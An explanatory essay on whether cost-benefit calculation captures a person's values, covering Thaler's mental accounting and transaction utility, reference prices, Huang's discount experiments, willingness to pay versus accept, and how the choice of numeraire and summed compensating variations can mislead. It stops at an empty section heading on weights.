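# Whether a Cost-Benefit Calculation Can Capture What a Person Values

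## What a cost-benefit calculation is, and why a discount is not yet a benefit

A cost-benefit calculation is a way of choosing between courses of action by putting numbers on the benefits and costs of each, subtracting the costs from the benefits, and comparing the results. Governments use it to judge dams and drinking-water standards, and people use a rougher version when they decide whether to change jobs or buy a coat. Economists, philosophers, decision analysts and psychologists have all studied it. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as a gain or a loss for the person who will live with the choice, and how much it counts, which has to be settled before the arithmetic can begin.

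In his 1999 article *Mental Accounting Matters*, the economist Richard Thaler described a friend who went shopping for a quilt. The store normally sold the model she liked for $200 in the double size, $250 in the queen and $300 in the king, but during a sale every size cost $150. She bought the king, although her bed was a double and the quilt hung over its sides.

One way to score each quilt is by its discount. The double then scores 50, the queen 100 and the king 150, so the king scores highest. Another way is to subtract what she pays for each quilt from what it is worth to her. Thaler doesn't say what each is worth to her, so suppose that, for use on a double bed, the double is worth $190, the queen $170 and the king $140.

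| Size | Normal price | Sale price | Money off | Worth to her (invented) | Worth minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | $200 | $150 | $50 | $190 | $40 |
| Queen | $250 | $150 | $100 | $170 | $20 |
| King | $300 | $150 | $150 | $140 | −$10 |

The two scorings rank the sizes in opposite orders. All three sizes cost the same, so the price she pays does not distinguish them. The discounts differ only because the store used to charge different prices, which she never paid, and they do not reflect her bed or her taste. By the invented values, she would be $50 better off buying the double than the king, and $10 better off buying nothing than buying the king.

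A shopper who doesn't want a quilt and has nobody to give one to "saves" $150 by buying the king, but he ends up $150 poorer. If the regular price had been $600, he would have "saved" $450 and still been $150 poorer.

Thaler's friend may simply have enjoyed the bargain. Thaler calls the perceived value of a deal "transaction utility", and Huang (2018), in *Thrill of the Deal*, asks whether buyers value the terms of a transaction apart from the good and whether the resulting distortions cost them money. If she did enjoy the bargain, her enjoyment counts as a benefit, but only at the amount it is worth to her, which can't be read off the price tag. In the example, she would have to value her enjoyment of the king's bargain at $50 more than her enjoyment of the double's for the two to come out equal.

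### The general form

Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, describes the professional version as a collection of techniques that weigh advantages against disadvantages in numerical terms, typically with money as the common currency. The idea underneath is plain enough. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, puts it as the thought that things are worth doing if their benefits outweigh their costs, and he remarks that anyone who proposed a project because it had little benefit and much cost would puzzle us. Written out for a single option, the calculation is

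net benefit = (benefit 1 + benefit 2 + …) − (cost 1 + cost 2 + …)

and the chooser works this out for every option and takes the one with the largest total.

Filling in that line requires defining several terms. The *baseline* is the situation the chooser compares each option with. For the quilts, it is not buying one, which scores zero. A *benefit* is a way in which an option leaves the person better off than the baseline does, and a *cost* is a way in which it leaves her worse off. A *value* is something the person cares about, such as a warm bed, a tidy one, or money in hand. The *yardstick* is the measure that determines what counts as a cost or a benefit and how much it counts. In the last column of the table, the yardstick is the buyer's own valuation in dollars. In the money-off column, it is the size of the price cut, which most people do not value.

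The true cost of a purchase is what the buyer would otherwise have done with the money. Essential Scholars' *Subjective Costs* (2023), an introduction to the economist James Buchanan's thinking on the subject, gives the example of someone who spends $15 on a film and so forgoes a $15 restaurant lunch, which is the film's true cost. Economists call the value of the best alternative that a person gives up by choosing an option its opportunity cost. Suppose that Thaler's friend would otherwise have spent the $150 on train journeys to see her sister, and that they were worth $180 to her. The double then gains her $10 instead of $40, and the queen loses her $10 instead of gaining her $20.

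According to Econlib's *Cost and the Agony of Choice*, Buchanan defined cost as the chooser's own evaluation of what she expects to forgo, so it exists only in her mind, always concerns the future, and cannot be shifted onto anyone else. Econlib's *Musings on Opportunity Cost* argues instead that cost is an objective, quantifiable fact about the world, because even if a person has a hundred options for the day, only one of them is what she would have done had she not gone to the park.

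These positions conflict less than they seem to. Whether the buyer would have spent the $150 on train tickets is a question of fact, and she can be wrong about it. People often defend a refusal to spend by naming a worthier purchase they would never have made. But evidence about the tickets alone can't settle how much the journeys would have mattered to her. Somebody has to apply a measure of value to the forgone journeys before they become a quantity, and here Buchanan seems right, at least about a calculation that aims to serve her. Sen makes a related point when he treats costs as forgone benefits, which puts costs and benefits in the same "space". A measure that covers the quilt but not the visits to her sister can't help her choose between them.

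People can state nearly any view in terms of costs and benefits. Sen thinks it plausible, though not certain, that one can read any argument for a project as pointing to a benefit and any argument against it as pointing to a cost. His example is the Narmada Dam in India, which would bring water to a great many people and drown the homes of many others. The decision to build it rested on cost-benefit analysis, and opponents objected that the analysis had ignored or underrated "human costs". Sen would also count the violation of somebody's right among the consequences of an act, so a calculation need not be limited to pleasure or profit. It does exclude acting from duty regardless of the consequences, as Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to do in the *Bhagavad Gita* when Arjuna recoils from a battle that will kill people he loves. But because nearly every other view fits the form, agreeing to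 use it brings the parties to a dispute no closer to agreeing on what to count.

Adding up benefits with fixed weights assumes that each further unit of a good thing is worth the same as the one before. Sen observes that in general we should expect otherwise. A buyer who would value one double quilt at $190 is unlikely to value five at $950. The error may be slight for small changes, but for large ones the analyst has to let the weights change with the quantities.

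### Franklin's method

The simplest procedure of this kind that people still recommend is Benjamin Franklin's. In 1772 the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley was considering a job offer from Lord Shelburne and wrote to Franklin for advice. Franklin replied that he lacked "sufficient Premises" to tell Priestley what to decide, but could tell him how to decide.

He called his method "Moral or Prudential Algebra". He would divide half a sheet of paper into two columns, headed *Pro* and *Con*, and over three or four days briefly note under each the motives that occurred to him for or against the step. Once he had them all in view, he tried to estimate their weights. Where one reason on each side seemed equal, he struck out both. Where one reason for the step seemed equal to two against it, he struck out all three, and where two against seemed equal to three in favour, he struck out all five.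 This showed him where the balance lay, and if another day or two brought nothing new of importance, he decided accordingly.

Franklin's procedure has merits, though he conceded that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebraic quantities. He claimed that he judged better, and was less likely to take a rash step, when he had considered each reason separately and comparatively and could see them all at once. Taking several days over it matters as much as using columns, because different motives come to mind at different times and whichever is uppermost tends to crowd out the rest.

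Franklin needs the yardstick when he strikes reasons out. To cancel one reason against two others, he must already be able to tell that they are equal in weight, and his method doesn't explain how. (He makes a weaker assumption earlier, when he decides which column a hint belongs in, because that takes some view of what counts as better or worse.) Suppose Thaler's friend had tried the method on the king-size quilt. Under *Con* she writes "costs $150" and "hangs over the bed". Under *Pro* she writes "warm" and "saves $150". The two sums look equal, so she strikes them both out. The quilt now counts as free, and she only has to decide whether the warmth outweighs the overhang. She has followed Franklin's rules, but she has mistakenly given the discount the same weight as the money she would spend. She could have caught the mistake only by having a view about what she values.

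Franklin seems to have understood that the weights had to be the chooser's own. In a letter to Priestley some years later, he wrote that another man in difficulties, with a little help from the moral algebra, might judge his own situation better than anyone else could. A problem arises when a doctor, a financial adviser or a ministry has to judge for someone else. Sen grants that spelling out our valuations in all personal decisions would make life unbearably complicated, but he finds a stronger case for doing so in public decisions, where people who took no part may want to know the reasons. An adviser who calculates for a client is surely closer to the public case, because the client did not set the weights and cannot check them unless the adviser writes them down.

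### Representing values and supplying them

People tend to confuse the question of whether numbers can represent a person's values at all with the question of where the numbers come from. Showing that numbers can represent those values does not show where the numbers come from.

In *Is choosing your favorite an optimization problem*, a post on a statistics blog, Phil Price (2021) recalls arguing that anyone who wants to choose the best option must be able to line the options up along one dimension. Much to his surprise, several thoughtful readers disagreed. A result in decision theory bears on this. For any finite set of options, numbers that reproduce a person's order of preference exist exactly when that order is complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). The order is complete if, for any two options, she finds at least one of them no worse than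 the other. It is transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

So Price has a modest point. Anyone who can rank all her options without going in a circle already has a single dimension, because she can number the ranks. But she can number them only after she has ranked the options, so the numbers don't help her do the ranking, and it is reasonable to doubt whether she can rank them all.

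The money-off column passes this test as easily as the other one, since it orders every pair of quilts and contains no circle. The numbers 50, 100 and 150 would faithfully represent the preferences of a shopper who cared only about the size of price cuts. They are consistent, but using them for Thaler's friend is a mistake because they represent someone else's values, or perhaps no one's.

A ranking is also not enough for a cost-benefit calculation. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 rank the double, queen and king just as well as 40, 20 and −10 do, but subtracting a cost from 3 is meaningless. Addition and subtraction make sense only when the gaps between the numbers mean something, so a yardstick must measure how much better one option is than another, not just their order.

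Decision theory in its usual form does not supply the values behind its numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. *Utility* can mean the strength of a person's desire for something, or a quantity that the theorist measures, or even defines, using that person's preferences; *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses both ideas. The difference matters to anyone who hopes for advice. If utility is strength of desire, a buyer could discover that she had bought the thing she wanted less. If the theorist defines utility from her preferences and reads those preferences off her purchases, whatever she bought gets the highest number, and no calculation with those numbers could show that she had made a mistake.

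The difficulty would remain even without money. Hansson points out that an analyst who left money out of the calculation would still have to compare deaths with diseases and environmental damage, and that there is no definite answer to how many cases of juvenile diabetes correspond to one death. Putting a dollar figure on each makes this comparison visible and gives people something to object to.

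Three ways of measuring a benefit have drawn most of the attention. The first uses money, and measures a benefit by the most a person would give up to get it, which economists call her willingness to pay. The second uses experience, and measures it by how good or bad the outcome feels to her while she lives through it. The third uses preference, and measures it by where the outcome ranks in her own ordering of the alternatives, which a utility function turns into numbers. These measures can rank the same options differently, even when the choice is between quilts. Thaler's friend was quite pleased with her king-size quilt, so a measure of how she felt that day might well have ranked it above the double, which comes out ahead on the invented dollar figures.

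## Setting the baseline: what a discount is compared with

A shopper has to list her options before she can score them. Suppose a shop has cut the price of a coat from $150 to $90. She could buy it, buy a different coat, look for the same one elsewhere, wait for a lower price, or buy nothing and keep wearing her old one. Buying nothing belongs on the list because a comparison among coats alone always ranks one of them best, even when every coat in the shop costs more than it is worth to her.

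She then needs a baseline. To rank her options, she can use any one of them, as long as she measures all the others from it. Say the coat is worth $70 to her, and a rival coat, cut from $100 to $90, is worth $100. If the baseline is buying nothing, the first coat scores −20 and the rival +10. If the baseline is the first coat, buying nothing scores +20 and the rival +30. The change of baseline raises every score by 20, so the order and the gaps stay the same.

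Scoring by discount breaks this rule because it measures each article from its own former price. The first coat scores 60 and the rival 10, but the 60 is measured from $150 and the 10 from $100, so the two scores can't be compared. The quilts had the same fault. Buying nothing has no former price, and if it scores zero, every discounted article scores higher.

### Acquisition utility and transaction utility

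Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, proposed that buyers make both comparisons and add the results. His model uses three prices. One is the price the buyer actually pays. Another is the "value equivalent" of the good, the sum of money that would please her exactly as much as getting the good as a gift. The last is the reference price, which is what she expects to pay or thinks it fair to pay. In simplified form:

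acquisition utility = value equivalent − price paid

transaction utility = reference price − price paid

Before adding the dollar differences, Thaler converts each one using a curve that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, on which each further dollar matters less than the one before and a loss matters more than an equal gain. He mentions in a footnote that one could put a weight on transaction utility. A weight of zero reduces the model to ordinary economic theory, and he reserves weights above one for "pathological bargain hunters".

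The economist Jennie Huang drops the curve and keeps the weight, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In Huang (2018), in *Transaction Utility and Consumer Choice*, a later version of *The Thrill of the Deal*, the buyer's total is

total = (worth − price) + α × (reference price − price)

where α is the weight, and she buys if the total is not negative. For the $90 coat the acquisition utility is 70 − 90 = −20, and the transaction utility, if she takes the old price as her reference, is 150 − 90 = 60. With α at one half the total is −20 + 30 = 10, and she buys a coat that is worth $20 less to her than she pays for it. Any α above one third has the same result.

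Setting the total to zero and solving for the price gives the most she would pay, (worth + α × reference price) ÷ (1 + α), which is about $97 for this buyer. If the shop prints $180 on the label instead of $150, she would pay up to about $107, although neither the coat nor her need for one has changed.

Thaler uses the model to describe what people do. It is poor advice, because she never receives the $60, and any pleasure she takes in the bargain may not be worth that much to her.

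### Where reference prices come from

Thaler thinks that a reference price depends mainly on fairness, and that fairness depends heavily on what the seller paid. He asked first-year business students what they would charge for a spare ticket to a sold-out hockey game. He assumed that the price they would charge a friend shows what they consider fair. When the ticket had cost them nothing and the going rate was $5, 68% would have given it to a friend, while 77% would have charged a stranger $5. Each group had only 26 to 31 students.

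Buyers also form reference prices from what they have paid before. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, tested this on more than 800 vending machines by randomly assigning them different base prices for three to six months, then moving them all to the same discounted prices. Xu concludes that past prices affect current demand. The design is strong because snack buyers facing the same price today differ only in what their machine used to charge, although a machine that was expensive for months may also have lost some of its regular customers.

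A seller can supply the reference price too. Thaler suggests that the owner of a run-down grocery could install a fancy bar, which would raise what customers expect to pay without improving the beer. A "suggested retail price" at twice the usual selling price can also raise that expectation, at less expense. He expected the deepest discounts on goods that people seldom buy and find hard to judge, and gave the example of home furniture, which is almost always on sale.

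According to Ariely and Kreisler (2017), in *Who doesn't love sales?*, Ron Johnson, the new chief executive of the department store JCPenney, replaced inflated list prices and coupons with plain prices at about the level customers had been paying after discounts. Customers left, the company lost $985 million within a year, and after it fired Johnson the list price of most items rose by 60% or more. But a retailer can lose money for many reasons at once, and we can't tell from this one case how much of the loss came from the change in pricing.

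### The beer and the calculator

The best-known evidence comes from a question Thaler put to regular beer drinkers on a course for executives. He asked them to imagine lying on a hot beach with only ice water to drink. A companion offers to bring back a bottle of their favourite brand from the only place nearby that sells beer, and will buy it if it costs no more than the price they name. Some respondents read that the place was a fancy resort hotel, others that it was a small, run-down grocery store. The median price they named was $2.65 for the hotel and $1.50 for the grocery store.

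The drinker gets the same bottle either way and drinks it on the beach, so he consumes none of the hotel's atmosphere. He also can't gain by naming a low figure, because there is no bargaining. His acquisition utility at any given price is therefore the same in both versions, and Thaler attributes the gap to the reference price. He reports that the gap stayed large even among people to whom he had explained at length why they should state their true maximum, which suggests that they weren't simply naming what they expected the beer to cost. The question was still hypothetical, however, and no one was spending money.

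At a price of $2, someone with these median answers would buy the beer from the hotel but not from the grocery. So a reference price can harm people by leading them to buy a coat they would be better off without, or to turn down a beer they would have enjoyed.

In another well-known problem, a person is about to buy a jacket and a calculator, and learns that a branch of the shop 20 minutes' drive away sells the calculator for $5 less. Most people say they would make the trip if the calculator costs $15, but not if it costs $125. Thaler's curve accounts for this, because the difference between $10 and $20 counts for more on it than the difference between $110 and $120. But the trip takes the same time and petrol and saves the same $5 in both cases, so the calculator's price gives her no reason to go in one case and not in the other.

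These results have held up fairly well. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, summarised by Chambers (2025) in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, Li and Feldman put 17 problems from Thaler's 1999 review to 1,007 Americans online, with about 500 answering each problem. They found support for 11, mixed support for three and none for three. Comments by a referee, Barnabas Szaszi, on an earlier draft suggest that the 20-minute drive was among the failures. Li and Feldman's explanation was that the drive may now cost more than $5, and Szaszi replied that in that case they shouldn't count it as a failed replication. He seems right, because when a trip plainly costs more than it saves, a sensible person stays put at either price, and the answers no longer show who is comparing the $5 with the wrong thing.

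### Holding the worth of the good fixed

With real goods, another possible explanation is that the higher original price makes the product seem better. A buyer may think a bottle of wine reduced from $40 to $20 is better than one that has always sold for $20, and buy it for that reason even if she doesn't care about bargains. Because her estimate of the wine's worth depends on the reference price, changing that price on the label changes both her estimate and the apparent discount.

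Huang avoided this problem by selling something with no qualities to judge. In her discount and mark-up game, 358 students at the University of Pennsylvania decided whether to buy a virtual product worth exactly $9 to them. A student who bought it earned $9 minus the price, and a student who declined earned nothing. The price was $6.72, $7.51, $8.03 or $8.42. Most screens also showed a randomly chosen "original price", which made the actual price look anything from 40% discounted to 40% marked up. Each student made 32 decisions, and Huang paid randomly chosen participants for one of theirs. Because the product was always worth $9, the original price gave students no information about its worth, so any effect on purchases must have had another cause.

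When the screen showed no original price, students bought 82.7% of the time. Huang attributes those refusals to a dislike of unequal splits, because most of the profit went to the seller at the higher prices. An apparent discount raised the purchase rate by 6.8 percentage points on average, and an apparent mark-up lowered it by 27.1.

To put a price on this, Huang compared two effects on the purchase rate. An extra dollar of earnings raised the rate by 18.4 percentage points, and an extra dollar of apparent mark-up lowered it by 14.4. Dividing the second number by the first shows that students would, on average, give up 78 cents of real money to avoid a dollar of mark-up. About half the students played a second version, in which the screen also showed what they would earn by buying, and there the figure fell to 37 cents.

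This game supports only limited conclusions. Every purchase earned at least 58 cents, so the false discounts pushed students towards the profitable choice, while the false mark-ups cost them money. Students also read on the screen that other participants had been offered the original price. A student who turned down a marked-up product may have resented paying more than the others, and fixing the worth at $9 does not prevent that. Thaler would count that resentment as transaction utility, since he ties reference prices to fairness, but it is quite different from the pleasure of a bargain.

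Huang's coupon game comes closer to the shopper's mistake. In it, 204 students each had a $5 coupon to use on one of two virtual products. In one round, item Y was worth $6 and cost $1 before the coupon, and item Z was worth $8 and cost $8. With the coupon, Y was free and earned the student $6, but used only $1 of the coupon's value. Z used the full $5, but the student still had to pay $3 and so earned only $5. Huang designed all six rounds so that the product that used up the coupon earned either $1 or $3 less than the other.

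Students took that product almost 30% of the time. From the slopes, Huang estimates that they gave up 57 cents of earnings for each extra dollar of discount. The lower estimate, 37 cents, comes from the students who saw their earnings on screen and passed the comprehension test on the first attempt.

These estimates are less reliable than the first game's. Only half the students passed the test at the first attempt, against 97% in the first game, though everyone had to pass before playing. When Huang displayed the earnings, the share falling for the coupon dropped to between 15% and 20%, and the effect of a larger discount was no longer statistically significant. Students also gave up a dollar 28.5% of the time to use the whole coupon when this added only 50 cents of discount. At 57 cents per dollar, that discount should have been worth about 29 cents to them. Some students probably wanted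 to use up the coupon regardless of the gain, or had miscalculated.

No one could lose money by buying in either game, so the experiments did not test the formula's prediction that people can buy at a real loss, as with the $90 coat. Huang wrote the paper for the academic job market in October 2018. It does not appear to have been published in a journal since, and no other team seems to have repeated the experiments.

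### Opportunity cost

Buying item Z was better than buying nothing, since it brought a gain of $5. It was a mistake only because buying Y would have brought a gain of $6. A shopper who asks only whether a thing is worth its price will miss such mistakes, because she hasn't counted the opportunity cost.

It is easy to count the money twice. Suppose a different coat is worth $120 to her and costs $90, and that she would otherwise spend the $90 on boots worth $130 to her. She can subtract the price from each, which leaves $30 for the coat and $40 for the boots, so the coat is the worse choice by $10. Or she can compare the two values directly, as with the quilt and the train journeys, and $120 − $130 again gives −$10. But she can't subtract both the $90 and the $130 from the coat's value, because the $90 would have bought the boots.

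No shopper can consider every possible use of $90 before buying a coat. Thaler describes a shortcut, which is to buy something only if its utility per dollar of price reaches a fixed threshold. In acquisition utility alone, the coat yields 33 cents per dollar and the boots 44. A shopper with a threshold of 40 cents turns down the coat and buys the boots without comparing them. If she has set the threshold well, she can use it instead of comparing alternatives, but if it is too low, she will buy many things worth only slightly more than they cost.

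Thaler believes that people keep separate thresholds for separate budgets, such as this month's clothes or entertainment, so they can end up spending money from one budget on something worse than they would have bought with the same money from another. He based this part of the theory on interviews with a small number of families and concedes that the interviews can't support statistical tests. He also sees some sense in the habit, because a strict budget for tempting things helps people resist them, even if it sometimes blocks a good purchase.

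He claims more generally that people give opportunity costs less weight than money out of pocket. Shane Frederick and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by offering people a purchase and reminding some of them that not buying would leave the money for other things. Fewer of those people chose to buy, although everyone already knows that unspent money remains available. The reminder seems to have led them to consider an option that the others had overlooked, though they may also have taken it as a hint that the experimenters thought the purchase unwise.

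### When a discount is a real gain

A discount still helps someone who wants the good at the new price, but how much it helps depends on what she would have done without the discount. The table below uses the earlier example of a coat reduced from $150 to $90, with three hypothetical shoppers who value the coat at different amounts.

| Worth to the shopper | Without the sale | With the sale | Gain from the sale |
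|---|---|---|---|
| $170 | Buys at $150 and gains $20 | Buys at $90 and gains $80 | $60 |
| $120 | Does not buy | Buys at $90 and gains $30 | $30 |
| $70 | Does not buy | Should not buy, since she would lose $20 | $0 |

Only the first shopper would otherwise have paid $150, so only she gains the full $60 on the label. But if a shop across the road sells the same coat for $95, she could have bought it there, and the sale is worth only $5 to her.

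A shopper who doesn't want a coat can still profit by reselling it. The coat is then worth at least what a buyer would pay her, minus fees, postage and the value of her time. If that comes to $115, the coat is a good purchase at $90. The estimate has to be based on what people pay for such coats second-hand, not on the label price.

The old price can also be evidence of quality. If the shop really sold this coat for $150 to people who knew about coats, a shopper who can't judge the cloth may reasonably raise her estimate of its worth from, say, $70 to $100. The coat is then worth buying at $90. Since the old price has already raised her estimate, she should not also count the $60 discount as a benefit.

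The old price may not be real. Huang cites the consumer organisation Consumers' Checkbook, which tracked prices at 19 American chains for 44 weeks from March 2017 and found that inflated original prices were widespread. In some of the worst cases, items were "on sale" more than 75% of the time. A price that hardly anyone pays is very weak evidence of what informed buyers think a coat is worth.

Some shops also show the lowest price of the previous 30 days. *Psychological Effects of Communicating Temporal Best Prices* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to buy when that price was below the current discounted price, and no more willing when the current deal was especially good by comparison. A recent lower price is a reason to hesitate if it suggests that the price will fall again, since waiting is one of the options. If the lower price won't come back, having missed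 it should not count against a coat she would be glad to have at $90.

### Removing the label

She can catch most of these mistakes by asking whether she would buy the coat at this price if the label with the old price were gone. Ariely and Kreisler make much the same point about a shirt reduced from $100 to $60, advising shoppers to compare the $60 with nothing, or with everything else that $60 would buy. Both comparisons matter because a coat can be worth more than $90 and still be a worse use of $90 than the boots.

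The first shopper in the table easily passes the test, and the last one fails it. A shopper with a coupon can apply the same test by writing the final price on each item, throwing the coupon away and then choosing. The test also works on mark-ups. The man on the beach can ask whether he would want a $2 beer if he did not know which shop it came from.

Covering the label has two problems. It removes any honest information about quality along with the temptation, so a shopper who can't judge cloth may need to use the old price as evidence of quality, after asking whether anyone ever paid it. She has also already seen the number. After reading $150, she may feel that the coat must be worth at least $100, and covering the label will not undo that. It is safer to decide what such a coat would be worth to her before she looks at the price.

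Huang's students faced only a partial version of the test, because the screens that displayed their earnings still showed the original price. She likens these screens to a friend who tells the shopper to think about what the product is worth and ignore the sale. With that help, the cost of avoiding a dollar of mark-up fell by about half, so part of the effect survived.

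## Measuring in money: willingness to pay

The quilt and coat examples used invented figures for what each item was worth to the buyer. To get real figures, an economist would measure the buyer's willingness to pay, the most she would pay for the item, or her willingness to accept, the least money she would take to go without it or lose it.

Suppose a tenant has $300 a month to spend after rent and food. Her flat has no garden, and the use of one would be as good for her as a quarter more spending money. She would then pay at most $60 a month for it, because $240 with a garden is as good as $300 without one (240 × 1.25 = 300). If the landlord offered her cash instead of the garden, she would want at least $75 a month, because $300 with a garden is as good as $375 without one.

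Economists also sort these sums by whether the change happens. If it does, the compensating variation is the sum that would leave her as well off as before, which is the $60 she could pay after getting the garden. If it doesn't, the equivalent variation is the sum that would leave her as well off as the change would have, which is the $75 she would need in place of the garden. The same definitions apply to a tenant who already has the garden and may lose it.

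| Change | Compensating variation (the change happens) | Equivalent variation (it does not happen) |
|---|---|---|
| She gains the garden | Pays up to $60 to get it | Accepts $75 or more to go without it |
| She loses the garden | Accepts $75 or more to bear the loss | Pays up to $60 to keep it |

Only two amounts appear in the four cells because the compensating variation for any change equals the equivalent variation for the reverse change, with the sign switched (Fleurbaey and Hammitt, 2024, *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*).

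Thaler's "value equivalent" of a coat is the amount of money that the buyer would value as much as receiving the coat as a gift. This is an equivalent variation, while the most she would pay for the coat in the shop is a compensating variation. The two should be almost the same if the coat costs a small part of her income.

### Why people ask for more than they would pay

Even a perfectly consistent tenant would ask for more money to go without something than she would pay to get it, because her budget limits only what she can pay. The difference should be small for small things. If she has $300 to spend and a window box is as good for her as 1% more spending money, she would pay up to $2.97 for it and accept $3.00 to go without it.

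Until a few decades ago, economists assumed that the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up was too small to matter for policy, according to *Environmental cost-benefit analysis*, a chapter in an OECD guide. Estimates since then have tended to show people asking for more than they would pay, sometimes by a wide margin. Sen agrees that theory predicts some gap, but he finds the margins in surveys about environmental losses much too large for theory to explain easily. Those surveys ask about hypothetical payments, so some of the excess may come from people who resent the suggestion that they should sell. Another possible explanation is Thaler's curve, on which a loss matters more than an equal gain, because people who regard a thing as already theirs may count giving it up as a loss.

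A person who asks what something is worth to her may therefore get two answers, and she has to decide which fits the choice she faces. At $68 a month, the tenant should neither rent the garden if she lacks it nor give it up if she has it. These answers are consistent because a tenant who already has the garden starts out better off.

A large gap between what someone would pay for a small thing and what she would accept to give it up deserves more suspicion. Suppose she would pay $10 for a lamp but, once she owns it, wants $100 to part with it. Given the tenant's budget and tastes, she could consistently ask for about $10.34. The other $90 may reflect something real, such as the memory of the friend who gave it to her. If she can't name such a reason, she could imagine that she doesn't own the lamp and can choose either it or $50. If she would take the $50, the $100 probably reflects her reluctance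 to give things up more than the benefit she gets from the lamp.

An analyst who works for other people must decide who is entitled to what before choosing a measure. The OECD chapter recommends using willingness to accept when people have a legitimate property right to what they lose. If a tenant's lease includes the garden, her landlord's plan to pave it over counts as a loss to her of $75 a month. If he let her use the garden as a favour, the same plan might count as a loss of only $60 a month, even though she feels the same about the garden.

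### Wealth, and losses that no sum would make good

If the tenant had $3,000 a month to spend, she would pay up to $600 for the garden and accept no less than $750 to go without it. Her willingness to pay would be ten times as high as before, even though she likes gardens no more.

A low figure is therefore ambiguous. The economist Nyborg observes in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making* that someone who would pay little for clearer water in a lake may not care about the lake, or may need the money badly. Someone who cares enormously about both the lake and the money could give a moderate figure.

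For one person choosing for herself, this ambiguity does no harm. Nyborg writes the effect of a small project on someone's well-being as

change in well-being = (value to her of an extra dollar) × (willingness to pay − cost)

Nobody knows the first factor, but it is positive, and it stays the same across all the options as long as each is small compared with her budget. Ranking the options by willingness to pay minus cost therefore gives the same order as ranking them by well-being. This is the best argument for using money to compare one person's options. It applies to most shopping, but not to buying a house or changing careers, which could make her so much richer or poorer that the value of an extra dollar to her would change.

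Money also fails as a measure when the stakes are very high. Someone who needs a drug to survive might give up everything she owns for it. The sum she pays then depends on her savings and shows only that she values the drug more than all of them. There may also be losses that no sum would make up for. Fleurbaey and Hammitt give the example of a large increase in a person's immediate risk of dying, for which plausibly no amount of money would compensate her. Her willingness to accept is then undefined, and an analyst who enters a very large number in its place has made up a valuation that she does not hold. (Some people refuse to name a price on principle, which is a different difficulty.) Fleurbaey and Hammitt set such cases aside for the rest of their argument because their algebra requires it, but patients deciding about risky surgery still have to weigh a large immediate risk of dying.

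### When the unit matters

An analyst expresses every gain and loss in units of one good, called the numeraire. This is usually money, but it could also be hours or years of healthy life. For one person, the choice doesn't change the verdict. Suppose she values an hour of her time at $30 and a cleaner would save her 2 hours for $50. Hiring the cleaner gains her 2 × 30 − 50 = 10 dollars, or 2 − 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.33 hours. As long as her rate stays at $30, switching from dollars to hours divides every score by 30, which can't turn a gain into a loss.

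When a project affects more than one person, the choice of unit can change whether it shows a net gain or a net loss. Suppose a new bus timetable saves Anna 1 hour, which she values at $100, and takes 2 hours from Ben, who values each at $20. The timetable produces a net gain of $60 (100 − 40) if measured in money, but a net loss of 1 hour if measured in time. The economist Kjell Arne Brekke wrote about this problem in a 1997 article, *The Numéraire Matters in Cost-Benefit Analysis*.

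Adding up dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to Anna and Ben, while adding up hours assumes that an hour does. If Anna values an hour at $100 and Ben at $20 only because she is richer, and an hour matters equally to both, then a dollar matters five times as much to Ben and the timetable does more harm than good. But a dollar may matter equally to both, and Anna may value her hour more because she would spend it with a dying parent. In that case her hour matters five times as much as his, and the timetable is an improvement. The figures of $100 and $20 don't show which case is true.

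Nyborg compares the missing information to an exchange rate. She can compare the prices of two computers in Norway without knowing the rate between kroner and dollars, but she needs it to compare either price with that of a computer in the United States. Similarly, one person's willingness to pay for different things is all in one currency, but comparing it with someone else's requires an exchange rate. Using survey data from 50 countries, Richard Layard and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the value of an extra dollar falls by 1.26% for each 1% rise in income. By that estimate, an extra dollar would matter about 18 times as much to someone with a tenth of another person's income.

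Nyborg illustrates the problem with a power line that must cross one of two recreation areas. The areas have the same number of visitors, with the same tastes, and the line would do the same physical damage to each. The visitors to one area are richer, so they would pay more to protect it. A government that follows total willingness to pay therefore runs the line through the poorer visitors' area, although the loss of well-being would be the same either way. If it later uses the same calculation to place a waste dump, it will put the dump there too.

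She concludes that the total measures net willingness to pay, "neither more nor less", and that analysts should call it that instead of "net benefits". This advice seems sound, because a reader who sees "net benefits: $60" beside the bus timetable will probably think that Anna's gain is bigger than Ben's loss, which nobody has shown.

Defenders of the total reply that when it is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test. Anna could pay Ben $50, which would leave her $50 better off and him $10 better off. Sen calls such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if Anna does pay, because both of them gain, and unconvincing if she doesn't, because Ben is still two hours worse off even though she could have paid him.

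### Going round in a circle

A test for comparing situations should at least not favor moving from one to another and then straight back. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that a sum of compensating variations can favor both moves, even when everyone has the same tastes. They use a diagram, but a small example makes the same point.

Suppose Anna's job leaves her $100 a week to spend and four days off, and Ben's leaves him $300 and two days off. Both of them score any job by multiplying the money by the days off, so Anna's job scores 400 and Ben's scores 600. Their employer is considering making them swap.

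- Anna would gain, and would pay up to $100 a week for the swap, since $200 and two days off also scores 400.
- Ben would lose, and would accept $50 a week to make up for it, since $150 and four days off also scores 600.

The total is +$50, so the employer swaps them. A week later he considers swapping them back. Now Ben would pay $100 and Anna would accept $50, so the total is again +$50. He can keep swapping them forever, and each swap will count as an improvement.

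Equivalent variations don't solve the problem, because each swap then scores −$50 and each arrangement comes out worse than the other. Requiring both totals to be positive before approving a change prevents two-step circles, but Fleurbaey and Hammitt construct a three-step circle that passes this test. They add that one person choosing for herself can't end up in such a circle, since a series of changes that she prefers at every step never returns her to the start. The circle arises when someone adds up sums of money from different people whose circumstances change along the way.

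### Weights

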